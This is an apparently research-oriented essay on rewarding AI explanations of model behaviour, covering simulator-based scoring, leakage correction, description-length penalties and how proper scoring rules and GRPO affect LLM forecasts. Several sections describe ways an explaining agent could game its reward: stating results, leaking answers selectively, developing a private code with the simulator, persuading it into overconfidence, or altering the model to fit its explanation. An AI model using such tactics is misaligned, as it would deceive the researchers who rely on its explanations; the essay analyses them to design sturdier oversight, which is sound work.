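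This training left out ten coins. For those coins, the R² between the stated bias and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

In their second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B stated rules about which requests it refuses. A jury of language-model judges scored whether each response fitted the rule, and training changed the rules to fit the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an outside model, then predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Before training, the rules made its predictions slightly worse than they were with no rule. After training, the rules produced 81% of the largest possible improvement in accuracy. In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to its rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

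Without precautions, the models often ended up giving "be safe" as their principle in every situation. This vague hedge satisfied a jury that checked only whether responses fitted the rule. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to specify what the model will write, what it won't, and under what conditions. They also chose jurors with opposed ethical views, who would disagree about what a vague rule implies. These measures still fail if the examples are one-sided. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were hardly any refusals for a precise rule to predict. Scoring a rule by how much it improves a simulator's forecast, compared with its forecast without the rule, would penalise "be safe" more directly, because the phrase barely changes the forecast.

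The same method can also work in reverse, changing the responses to fit the rules. This is useful for safety, and it cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. But an agent that explains a model must not be able to alter that model, or it could make a false explanation true by changing the model.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an explainer on the log score of a simulator that imitates people. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text, with the help of hints such as "look for em dashes". They first collected 21,263 human judgements, of which just 51.3% were correct. They then trained small neural networks to predict these judgements from the text and the hints, and stopped changing them. The explainer's reward was 1 + ln q, with a minimum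 of −5, where q is the predicted probability that a person will answer correctly. (Subtracting a score without hints would have made no difference, because the training only compared explanations of the same text.)

In a new experiment with 693 people, the trained explainer's hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 51.0% for hints from an explainer trained on an AI judge's preferences. Accuracy was 55.1% when judgements from a language model imitating people replaced the human judgements in the simulator's training data, so the model's judgements were a poor substitute.

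Training a model to predict may be easier than training it to explain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to forecast how edits to a prompt would change their own responses, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training on open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

### Stating the answers

The easiest way to game a simulator is to give it the results. If the agent writes "the first ablation will abolish the effect and the other two won't", a simulator that takes this as true could gain up to 2.97 bits, more than from the specific explanation above. This is cheating if the agent has seen the results. Otherwise, the agent is making three forecasts, which the researchers can reward even though they don't explain anything.

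Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for models that explain their own answers. An explanation leaks if a simulator can name the model's answer from it without seeing the question. They calculate how much explanations improve the simulator's accuracy, separately for cases that leak and cases that don't, then average the results, weighting the two figures equally. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other ten raise it by 2. The average over all 100 explanations is 27.2 points, but the adjusted score is 16.

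Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, because a good reason for an answer usually reveals the answer. The specific explanation above also leaks, since it practically states the result of the third ablation. Their correction limits how much leaking cases can dominate the score, but it creates a smaller loophole. In the example, each case that doesn't leak counts nine times as much as one that does, so an explainer that can control when it leaks could raise its score by hiding the answer only where its explanation works best.

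Leakage can also be hard to detect. Shu and colleagues banned verdicts from their hints, but the wording could still suggest one. For a text whose author was "pumped but pretty nervous", a hint about neatly balanced contrasts suggests that a machine wrote it, while one about informal, emotional language suggests a person. Some of the improvement to 63.7% may therefore come from people inferring the explainer's opinion. This would still have some value, since the language model that stood in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time.

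A more reliable remedy is to choose the questions after the agent has written its explanation. In ALMANACS, the simulator never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict, so no explanation could leak that answer. The agent could still try to list the answer to every question an examiner might ask. This is easy with three possible ablations, but thousands would require a very long list, which a penalty for length would discourage.

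### Private codes

If the explainer and the simulator train together, they may develop a code. The explainer could start writing "notably" whenever it expects an ablation to succeed, and the simulator could learn to respond to the word. The score would rise, although no other reader would learn anything from the word.

Natural-language autoencoders, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, are trained in a way that can encourage a private code between two models. One model describes an activation in words, the other reconstructs the activation from the description, and both are trained on how close the reconstruction is. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the descriptions to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had not trained with either model. Given descriptions from four published autoencoders,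 it picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time, so the descriptions are not entirely a private code.

However, another check found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in these descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been reading. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can infer from them that the text is about somebody's real name, and two resemble the correct surname. A reward for reconstruction therefore rewards useful information even when it comes in false statements.

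When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three models, the descriptions became more informative but less reliable. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations it could refer to, not just for getting close to one. It lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, so most claims still fail the check, and the descriptions were about as useful as before. The figures may overstate the problem somewhat, since a model can represent things that its text doesn't mention, and a language model did the judging.

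A fresh simulator therefore protects against codes that only one pair of models understands. It helps less against associations that all language models share, and it doesn't test whether the claims are true. Researchers could also have a third model reword each explanation before the simulator reads it. This would remove most signals hidden in the choice of words, but it could make a precise claim vaguer.

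### What the simulator already knows

An explanation can improve predictions without containing any information about the model under study. Mills and colleagues give the example of a lecture on calculus, which would help a simulator predict the answers of any model that is good at calculus. They avoided this problem by asking only questions without an objectively correct answer.

In the ablation example, suppose the simulator hasn't been given the laboratory's record and starts from 50%. An agent that writes "most ablations fail" might lower the simulator's forecast to 20%, for an average gain of 0.28 bits per ablation. To avoid rewarding such a statement, the researchers should give the simulator their records, and everything else except the explanation, before it makes its unaided forecast.

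For a stricter comparison, Lek and colleagues replace the explanation with one written for a very similar case that has a different answer. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book, a description that mentions only the lending is equally useful for both and scores zero. The researchers could likewise substitute an explanation of a different component. But this score also rises if the substitute is misleading. Suppose the real explanation raises the probability of a successful ablation from 20% to 25%, and the substitute lowers it to 5%. The score is then 2.32 bits, of which 0.32 come from the real explanation and 2 from the misleading substitute. Lek and colleagues report the two parts separately, and researchers should reward an agent only for the first.

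### Persuading the simulator

An agent might also write with more conviction than its evidence supports. Under the log score, this normally lowers its score, as overclaiming does in a forecast.

This protection depends on rewarding the agent for actual results, and it disappears if the reward is a reader's approval. In the study by Shu and colleagues, an AI judge compared pairs of explanations for AI-written texts and preferred the one that suggested a human author in over 83% of cases. People who used explanations from a model trained on these preferences recognised only 45.7% of the AI texts, fewer than they would have by tossing a coin.

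An agent can also benefit from persuading the simulator to be overconfident if the researchers keep only the explanation with the highest score. Suppose the agent believes an ablation has an 80% chance of succeeding but persuades the simulator to predict 99%. It gains 2.31 bits instead of 2 if the ablation succeeds, and loses much more if it fails. As in the forecasting contests, an agent that cares only about finishing first may accept that risk. Testing each explanation on many separate results reduces this incentive but doesn't always remove it.

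### Right predictions, wrong cause

None of these safeguards ensures that an explanation identifies the right cause. Suppose the component actually responds to long messages rather than confident ones. Confident users tend to write long messages and hesitant users short ones, so on 95% of ordinary prompts, the confidence explanation correctly predicts whether the model will agree. If the simulator assigns 50% to each outcome without the explanation and 95% to the predicted outcome with it, the agent gains an average of 0.71 bits per prompt from a false explanation.

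The researchers can show that the story is wrong by testing it on short, confident messages and long, hesitant ones. It predicts every one of these wrongly and loses 3.32 bits on each, so its total gain turns negative once they make up more than about 22% of the test. An ordinary held-out set may contain very few of them, so the researchers have to create more by intervening on the supposed cause.

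In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such interventions to train an explainer of reward models, which score language models' responses during training. The explainer named features that might make a reward model prefer one response to another. The researchers added each feature to the less favoured response and removed it from the other. A claim passed if the first response's score rose and the second's fell. Training on these results raised the pass rate from 32% to 48% for an explainer based on Qwen3-4B. Across three reward models and three explainers, the pass rate after training was between 38% and 48%.

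Some of these failures may come from the rewriting, because it is hard to change one feature without changing others. Making a message sound more confident, for example, often makes it longer. Karvonen and colleagues used language-model judges to filter out edits that changed several things at once, but judges can miss some of those changes. Results also depend on the kind of intervention. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a known hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

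Edits to a prompt also show only which features of the input matter, not which component of the network is responsible. Ablations can help identify the component, but disabling one may remove an effect that arises elsewhere and passes through it. The researchers could therefore also copy the fine-tuned component into the original model, which agreed with only 4% of the false statements. If the agent is right that fine-tuning changed this component and nothing else important, the rate of agreement should rise towards 60%. If the component only passes on a signal from elsewhere, the rate should stay near 4%.

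## Charging explanations for their complexity

An agent whose explanation fails one of these tests can usually patch it. If copying the component into the original model leaves that model's rate of agreement near 4%, the agent can add that the component only works together with a second one that fine-tuning also changed. This may be true, but the agent can add a clause after every failure, and an explanation with enough special clauses fits any set of past results. In the extreme case, the explanation is just a list. Of the laboratory's 100 earlier ablations, 20 abolished the effect under study, and an agent could "explain" this by naming the 20 components that matter. The list fits all 100 results but doesn't help predict the next one.

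### The two-part code

Imagine that the researchers want to send the hundred results to a colleague in as few bits as possible. They first send an explanation, then the results, using shorter codewords for results that the explanation makes more probable. The total length is

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation H, and the second term is the number needed to state the results x given H. The minimum description length principle recommends the explanation with the lowest total. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe it as a version of Occam's razor, since a complex explanation has to shorten the description of the data to make up for its own length.

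A colleague who knows only the 20% base rate needs about 72 more bits to reconstruct the hundred results. With the list, the colleague needs no more bits, but the list itself takes about 7 bits to say that twenty components matter and 69 to say which ones. The total is 75.5 bits, so the list is slightly worse than no explanation.

The same sum has a Bayesian reading. The colleague must be able to tell where the explanation ends, so no codeword can be the beginning of another. For any such code, the values 2^(−L(H)) add up to at most 1 over all possible explanations, so they can serve as prior probabilities. With the sign reversed, the total length is then

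log₂ 2^(−L(H)) + log₂ P(x | H)

which is a log prior plus a log likelihood. Imitative generalisation maximises the same kind of sum, but gets its prior from people's judgements of plausibility. Here a 60-bit explanation automatically has a prior of about one in a billion billion.

Both parts are in bits, so they can be compared directly. A 60-bit explanation that gains 1.2 bits per result over the baseline makes up for its length after 50 results. If it gains only 0.08 bits per result, as the agent's explanation did over the same model without it, it needs 750 results. A lookup table of fair coin flips uses one bit to record each flip and saves one bit per flip, so its net saving is at most zero, however long it gets.

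### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a similar sum, which it calls surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies it to a small logic circuit with eight inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The table shows how the total falls as an explanation includes more of the circuit's structure.

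| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the first observation removes more than half of the surprise and adds only one bit to the explanation. The last observation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, completes the explanation because a statement or its negation is always true.

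The third row shows a risk of rewarding explanations step by step. The pattern of NOT gates is charged 15 bits and saves 15.08. With a charge 1% higher, the pattern would have been rejected, and the agent might never have reached the 23-bit explanation.

ARC also uses the total to decide when a lookup table is acceptable. If a network has memorised some facts and no explanation has a lower total than the table, the table is good enough.

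The result depends on what the researchers want to explain. If they only wanted to transmit the 256 outputs, "always TRUE" would do it in a few bits. That description predicts every output but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. Anyone who wants to know the mechanism has to include facts about it in the data, such as the results of the ablations.

### Charging for adjustable numbers

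Many explanations contain numbers that the agent can tune, such as how steeply the chance of abolition rises with a component's activity. With n results, the agent can usually determine such a number only to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so any further digits are wasted. Stating the number to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes an explanation by this amount for each adjustable number, which is 3.3 bits per number with a hundred results.

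The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 1.44 bits for each number tuned to the data, regardless of how many results there are. This charge corrects for an explanation scoring better on the data used to tune it than on new data from the same source. AIC suits researchers who mainly want good forecasts, since it keeps small effects that BIC would drop. But it also keeps a useless number about 16% of the time, compared with 3% for BIC at a hundred results. Both are approximations for large samples, and neither charges for special clauses written in words.

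A Bayesian marginal likelihood needs no separate penalty for complexity. Suppose one explanation predicts that ablating components of a certain type abolishes the effect 80% of the time, and another assumes only that there is some fixed rate, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely in advance. Eight of ten such ablations then abolish the effect. The first explanation gave this exact sequence of results a probability of about 1 in 149. The second gave it the average of r⁸(1 − r)² over all rates r, which is 1 in 495. The second explanation scores 1.73 bits lower because it spread its probability over rates that didn't occur. The BIC penalty would have been 1.66 bits and the AIC penalty 1.44 bits.

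The automatic penalty depends on the prior. If the agent doubles the range of values it considers possible for a coefficient, the penalty normally grows by about one bit, even though the best-fitting value and the fit stay the same.

### Predicting each result before seeing it

The flexible explanation can also forecast the ablations one at a time. Its first forecast is a 50% chance of success, and after s successes in m ablations, it gives the next one a chance of (s + 1)/(m + 2). The probabilities it gave to the ten results multiply to 1 in 495 again, whatever order the successes came in. This is called prequential scoring. The log scores of successive forecasts add up to the log of the marginal likelihood. The flexible explanation loses its 1.73 bits because its forecasts are vague while there are still few results from which to estimate the rate.

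Finzi and colleagues use this idea to estimate how much a neural network has learned. They have the network predict each piece of training text before learning from it, and add up how much worse these predictions were than the finished network's. The sum estimates the number of bits of structure in the network. Counting the bits needed to store every weight would greatly overstate this number, especially for a large network trained on little data. They acknowledge that separating structure from noise in this way rests on a heuristic argument.

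### When held-out tests make a charge unnecessary

Researchers don't need a separate charge for complexity if, as in prequential scoring, the agent fixes its explanation before the results exist and they reward only the gain on those results. The agent can't have fitted a special clause to results that didn't exist yet, so the list of twenty components gains nothing on the next ablation. Charging for length as well would penalise complexity twice. A 60-bit explanation that gains 1.2 bits on each of 20 held-out results beats the baseline by 24 bits, but would score −36 bits after the charge.

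Testing on held-out results no longer removes the need to charge for complexity if the researchers use the same results to choose among many explanations. When the baseline is correct, a single explanation has at most a 5% chance of gaining 4.3 bits or more. If an agent submits 1,000 explanations and the researchers keep the best, they must require a gain of 14.3 bits to keep that chance at or below 5%. The extra 10 bits are log₂ 1,000, the number needed to identify the explanation they kept, so the selection brings back a charge for complexity. An agent that revises its explanation after each score creates the same problem more slowly. The simplest remedy is to test the final version on fresh results.

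Held-out tests also can't measure the accuracy of clauses they don't cover. An agent could add that the component works in reverse on Welsh prompts, and if the test has no Welsh prompts, the clause won't affect the score. A small penalty per bit would remove such padding. It would also deter an agent from listing an answer to every question an examiner might ask. With 1,000 possible ablations and a base rate of 20%, a full list takes about 722 bits, but a test on 20 of them can improve the score by only about 14 bits.

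Length is a less reliable guide when the explanation has to work on cases unlike those in the test. In the husky example, penalising length would favour the wrong rule, because "white pixels at the bottom" is shorter than a description of the dog.

### A system that selects equations by evidence

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, combine a language model's guesses with a marginal likelihood. Their system looks for equations that describe an experiment, such as how fast an enzyme works in the presence of a drug. It repeats four steps:

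1. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations with adjustable coefficients.
2. A numerical program fits the coefficients, calculates each equation's marginal likelihood and keeps up to 12 equations.
3. The program chooses the experiment that it expects to reveal most about which equation is right and what its coefficients are.
4. The language model sees the new result, the evidence for each equation and the errors each one makes, and proposes three more.

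Yuh and colleagues tested the system on simulated tasks from four benchmarks. It had the lowest final prediction error on all four, beating other research agents and direct predictions by the same language model. On three of the benchmarks it sometimes recovered the exact form of the true equation, which its main rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, never did. The comparison of prediction errors on BoxingGym leaves out 7 of LLM-AutoSciLab's 15 runs, so the size of the system's advantage there is uncertain.

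A second experiment isolates the effect of selecting by evidence. In each of 217 runs, the language model and the numerical program had the same 20 observations and the same 12 equations, one of which was true. The table shows how often each picked the true one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Language model's choice | Highest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | Enzyme reactions | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
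| BoxingGym | Ecological and statistical processes | 5 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| ForceBench | Forces and motion | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| NewtonBench | Altered physical laws | 63 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| All | | 79.3% | 84.8% |

Choosing equations by evidence worked much better than letting the language model choose on two benchmarks and somewhat worse on the other two. Perhaps what the language model had learned about the usual form of physical laws was a better prior on NewtonBench than the system's own, which gives every equation in the pool equal probability. When the language model chose both the equation and its coefficients, the average prediction error was 61% of the error from predicting directly. Fitting the coefficients numerically lowered this to 37%, and also choosing the equation by evidence lowered it to 21%.

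The system penalizes only part of an explanation's complexity. Because the priors are equal, a long equation gets no larger penalty than a short one with the same coefficients, up to a fixed limit (usually six coefficients and fifteen operations). The language model may also write ordinary numbers into an equation. It has seen the data, so it could tune these numbers to fit, and the marginal likelihood would be calculated as if they had been known in advance. The evidence also isn't a true prequential score, because the model proposes many of its equations after seeing the results that support them. The prediction errors don't have this problem, because they come from cases that the system never used.

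*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) presents a related system, ModelSMC, which also weights a language model's proposals by how well they explain the data. Its stated limits include the computation needed to simulate every candidate many times and its reliance on the language model to propose the right structure. Both systems need candidates that a computer can run, so neither could score an explanation written in words, like the one about confident users.

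### The language decides what is short

Description length depends on the language used. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, which depends only on the languages. With enough data the constant stops mattering. But it can easily be thousands of bits, far more than any difference between two explanations of about 60 bits each.

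Even in the circuit example, the count depends on a choice of language. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit because the only alternative considered is an AND. If the designer could have picked from four types of gate, this observation would take two bits, as would each of the seven matching pairs, and the full explanation would take 31 bits instead of 23. The equation-finding system has a similar weakness, since two ways of writing the same equation can receive different priors and therefore different evidence.

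Researchers should at least fix the language before the agent writes anything, so that the agent can't invent a one-bit word for its favourite hypothesis. For explanations in English, they could measure complexity as −log₂ of the probability that a fixed language model gives to the text. This is easy to calculate, but it penalizes strange ideas more than familiar ones, even when the agent has discovered something really new.

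### Complexity that the count misses

Technical terms can make an explanation look much simpler than it is. "This component is an induction head" is a short sentence, but experts can derive many predictions from it because they know that an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps the model repeat what came next. Only readers who know the term can derive any predictions from the sentence. Its length is therefore a conditional description length, the number of bits needed to describe something to someone who already has certain knowledge.

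That discount is fair if the knowledge existed beforehand and applies to many models, but not if the agent put it there. "The component behaves as described in my notes" is even shorter, and the notes could contain a thousand special cases. The researchers should therefore count everything the agent wrote that the simulator uses toward the explanation's complexity. They also need to know what the simulator was trained on, because if its training data included a detailed study of this model, the study's title could stand in for all of its findings.

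Auxiliary assumptions are harder to catch. To predict the result of an ablation, the simulator needs assumptions beyond the explanation itself, such as that no other component will take over the disabled one's job. Suppose the explanation predicts 20 past ablations and gets 17 right, and the agent then says that a backup component took over in the other three. Without a penalty for this addition, the explanation would have a perfect record. But stating that there were three exceptions and which ones they were takes 14.5 bits, more than the 12.2 bits of surprise that would remain if the agent had given each prediction an 85% chance. To prevent repairs that aren't penalized, the simulator can write down its assumptions before the first test and keep them for all the others. Any later change then counts as part of the explanation and adds to its complexity penalty.

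### When the charge is too high

A high penalty per bit of length makes vague explanations attractive again. In the three held-out ablations of the previous section, the specific explanation about confident users gained 2.42 bits, and "the component may play some role in this behaviour" gained 0.23. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English, they are about 218 and 50 bits long. If each bit of length subtracts a full bit from the score, the specific explanation scores about −216 and the vague one about −50. The agent would do best to write nothing or, if it had to write something, the vague sentence.

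Subtracting the full charge would be right only if the explanation were never used to predict anything beyond those three ablations. If the researchers expect to use it for 300 results, the test has measured about 1% of its benefit, so they should subtract about 1% of the charge. The specific explanation then scores 2.42 − 2.18 = 0.24, and the vague one scores 0.23 − 0.50 = −0.27. The margin is narrow, because the specific explanation's score becomes negative if they subtract more than 1.1% of the charge.

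Nobody knows in advance how often an explanation will be useful, so the researchers have to guess the charge. If they test on fresh results, they should guess low, because too high a charge removes the explanations they wanted, which is worse than the padding a low charge lets through.

### Simple rules with complicated behaviour

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* illustrates a more basic objection to preferring short explanations with Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, along with many larger structures.

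ARC estimates that stating the game's rules takes perhaps 200 bits. But a regularity, such as a correlation between distant cells, might only make sense in terms of a pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to write down at one bit per cell. This gap can grow without limit because the same rules allow ever larger patterns. An agent with a strong preference for short explanations would always cite the rules. The rules are true and determine everything that happens, but a reader who wants to know why those two cells are correlated learns nothing from them.

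The ablation example has the same structure. The explanation "The model was fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts with this script" is brief and correct. Anyone with the transcripts, the original model and enough computing power could repeat the fine-tuning and calculate the result of disabling the component. The explanation that mentions the component is longer and in principle adds no information.

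One reply is to limit the reader's computing power. Finzi and colleagues define a two-part code that only admits programs which finish within a set time. An observer without such a limit can simulate the Game of Life from its rules, but one with a tight limit does better by learning what kinds of objects appear and how they move, even though this takes more bits to state. The longer explanation scores better because it predicts more within the time allowed. A simulator is already a reader with limited computing power. If the bare rules don't improve its forecasts, they gain nothing, whereas a 250-bit account of the pattern that gains 1.2 bits per result makes up for its length after about 210 results.

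ARC's own reply is about how much compute it takes to find long explanations. Gliders can only cause a large correlation if they often emerge by chance from random cells. A search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does will therefore find gliders just as quickly. More generally, ARC hopes that finding an explanation never takes more compute than finding and running the model it explains, so that one could search for explanations while training the model. ARC considers this plausible but has neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample.

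The first reply is more useful for setting rewards because it helps identify which long explanations are worth their length. The second is relevant to whether an agent can find those explanations with an acceptable amount of compute. Even if ARC's conjecture is true, researchers who start with a finished model might need as much compute to explain it as its developers used to train it.

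## What language models do when their forecasts are scored

Training with a score makes some of a language model's answers more likely and others less likely, and the score only partly determines which ones. The model doesn't calculate which forecast will score best, the way the agent in the proofs does, so researchers have to test whether a proper score makes it more honest or bolder. Models trained without a proper score hedge on some tasks and overclaim on others.

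### Five proper scores as training rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on yes/no questions about news events, such as whether the March 2026 report would show that US consumer prices had risen at least 4% in a year. The model read summaries of articles from before a cut-off date, then stated a probability. The researchers trained it on 7,076 questions whose answers were already known and tested it on another 965, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes".

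They trained five versions that differed only in the reward. Three used the log, Brier and spherical scores respectively. The other two used scores that weight some decision thresholds much more than others. One, Beta(2,8), gives the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%, and the other, Beta(8,8), to thresholds around 50%.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Log scores use natural logarithms. The last row shows the results for a forecaster who always reports 27%, the share of "yes" answers in the training questions.

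| Reward | Log score | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
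| 27% every time | −0.5982 | 0.2040 | 0.015 | 0.500 | – |

Training with each of the five rewards lowered the model's Brier penalty by more than chance would explain. Training with the log reward doubled the model's information gain over always forecasting 27%, from 0.06 to 0.12 bits per question, which is still small.

The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and their forecasts matched the observed frequencies better. This suggests that the untrained model gave unlikely events too much probability. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, less random variation and more information about the outcomes. Under the log and Brier rewards, about 60% of the improvement came from less bias, so training mostly changed how the model turned its information into probabilities.

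Beta(8,8) probably gave a weak result because only about 0.4% of its weight falls on thresholds below 20%, so a model loses almost nothing by reporting 2% instead of 10%. Most of the events were unlikely, which made Beta(8,8) a poor choice of reward.

The main comparison used one training run per reward, so small differences could be luck. When the researchers trained three runs each with the log and Brier rewards, the Brier-trained models lost their lead. Average discrimination was identical, and the log-trained models had slightly lower Brier penalties (0.1651 against 0.1662). They were also better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The Brier-trained models' forecasts still contained both more information about the outcomes and more random variation, which might suit researchers who average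 several forecasts.

The study has other limits. The researchers clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log reward never fell below −6.9. Some versions wrote seven times as much as others, so the versions didn't use equal computation. All five versions used the same training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software produced the questions.

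### How training can undo a proper score

For each question, the training method samples eight answers from the model and scores them against the outcome. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The standard version, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly.

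Subtracting the average is harmless because the scores of the other seven answers don't depend on the eighth. The average also includes an answer's own score, but this only shrinks its expected advantage by one eighth.

Dividing by the spread is different because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose the ablation has an 80% chance of abolishing the effect, and the model's three answers are 75%, 80% and 85%. The standard deviation of their log scores is 0.07 bits if the effect disappears and 0.30 bits if it survives. Dividing by these figures reduces the penalty for overclaiming about fourfold relative to the reward.

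| Answer | Expected advantage after subtracting the average | Expected advantage after also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.002 | −0.76 |
| 80% | +0.008 | +0.04 |
| 85% | −0.005 | +0.71 |

With subtraction alone, training favours the honest answer. With division, it favours the highest one. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation which implies that the model's best report becomes

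best odds = true odds × (spread if the effect survives / spread if it disappears)

In the example, this gives odds of about 16 to 1, or 94%. As the answers rise, the ratio of the spreads grows, so the best report rises too, until the answers are close to 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, the answers fall towards zero instead.

Switching to another proper score doesn't help. When the answers lie close together around a probability p, the ratio of the spreads is about p/(1 − p) under any smooth strictly proper score, because propriety fixes the ratio of the score's slopes under the two outcomes.

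Bereket and Leskovec first checked this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own frequency of "yes" answers. A simple model trained with division ended up reporting the lowest or highest permitted probability (1% or 99%) for every category, while the same model trained without it learned the true frequencies.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with the log score on results from a real biology experiment. The model had to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. On genes left out of training, its calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 67% with division and 68% without, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

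Of these studies, this one comes closest to training on research outcomes with a proper score. But the researchers selected equal numbers of strong and weak effects, and strong effects are rare in the full data. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would find strong effects when they are rare.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In experiments with the model GLM-4.5-Air, division made forecasts too sharp under both the log and Brier scores, and accuracy again barely changed.

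Without division, training on the Brier score lowered the model's penalty on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626. Before training, the model picked the right outcome 41.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% for guessing, but it was so overconfident that its log score was no better than that of splitting the probability equally between the outcomes.

The trained model also had to search for its own evidence, so Ye and colleagues could check whether the reward had improved its research. They gave articles found by the trained and untrained models to several forecasters. The trained model's articles lowered the Brier penalty by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the forecaster. When both models used the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better forecasting rather than better searching.

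Another version of the model had learned to forecast from articles supplied to it. When it had to do its own research, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Rewarding a model for using supplied articles well doesn't seem to teach it to search for more evidence.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on a task closer to the ablation example. Three of the models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve a program's results and half to worsen them. All five then saw each program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 changes because some runs failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

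In the table, R² measures how closely the predictions followed the results, with 1 as a perfect match. The slope is how much the predicted change rose, on average, for each unit of actual change.

| Model | Direction correct | R² | Slope | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
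| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes, but this doesn't mean the models were hedging. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would have a slope equal to its R², and it would underestimate the largest changes because it couldn't foresee everything that caused them.

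All five slopes are higher than that. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is the average actual change per unit of predicted change. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averaged only about 0.8. The models therefore overclaimed from the perspective of someone who has a prediction and wants to know what will happen.

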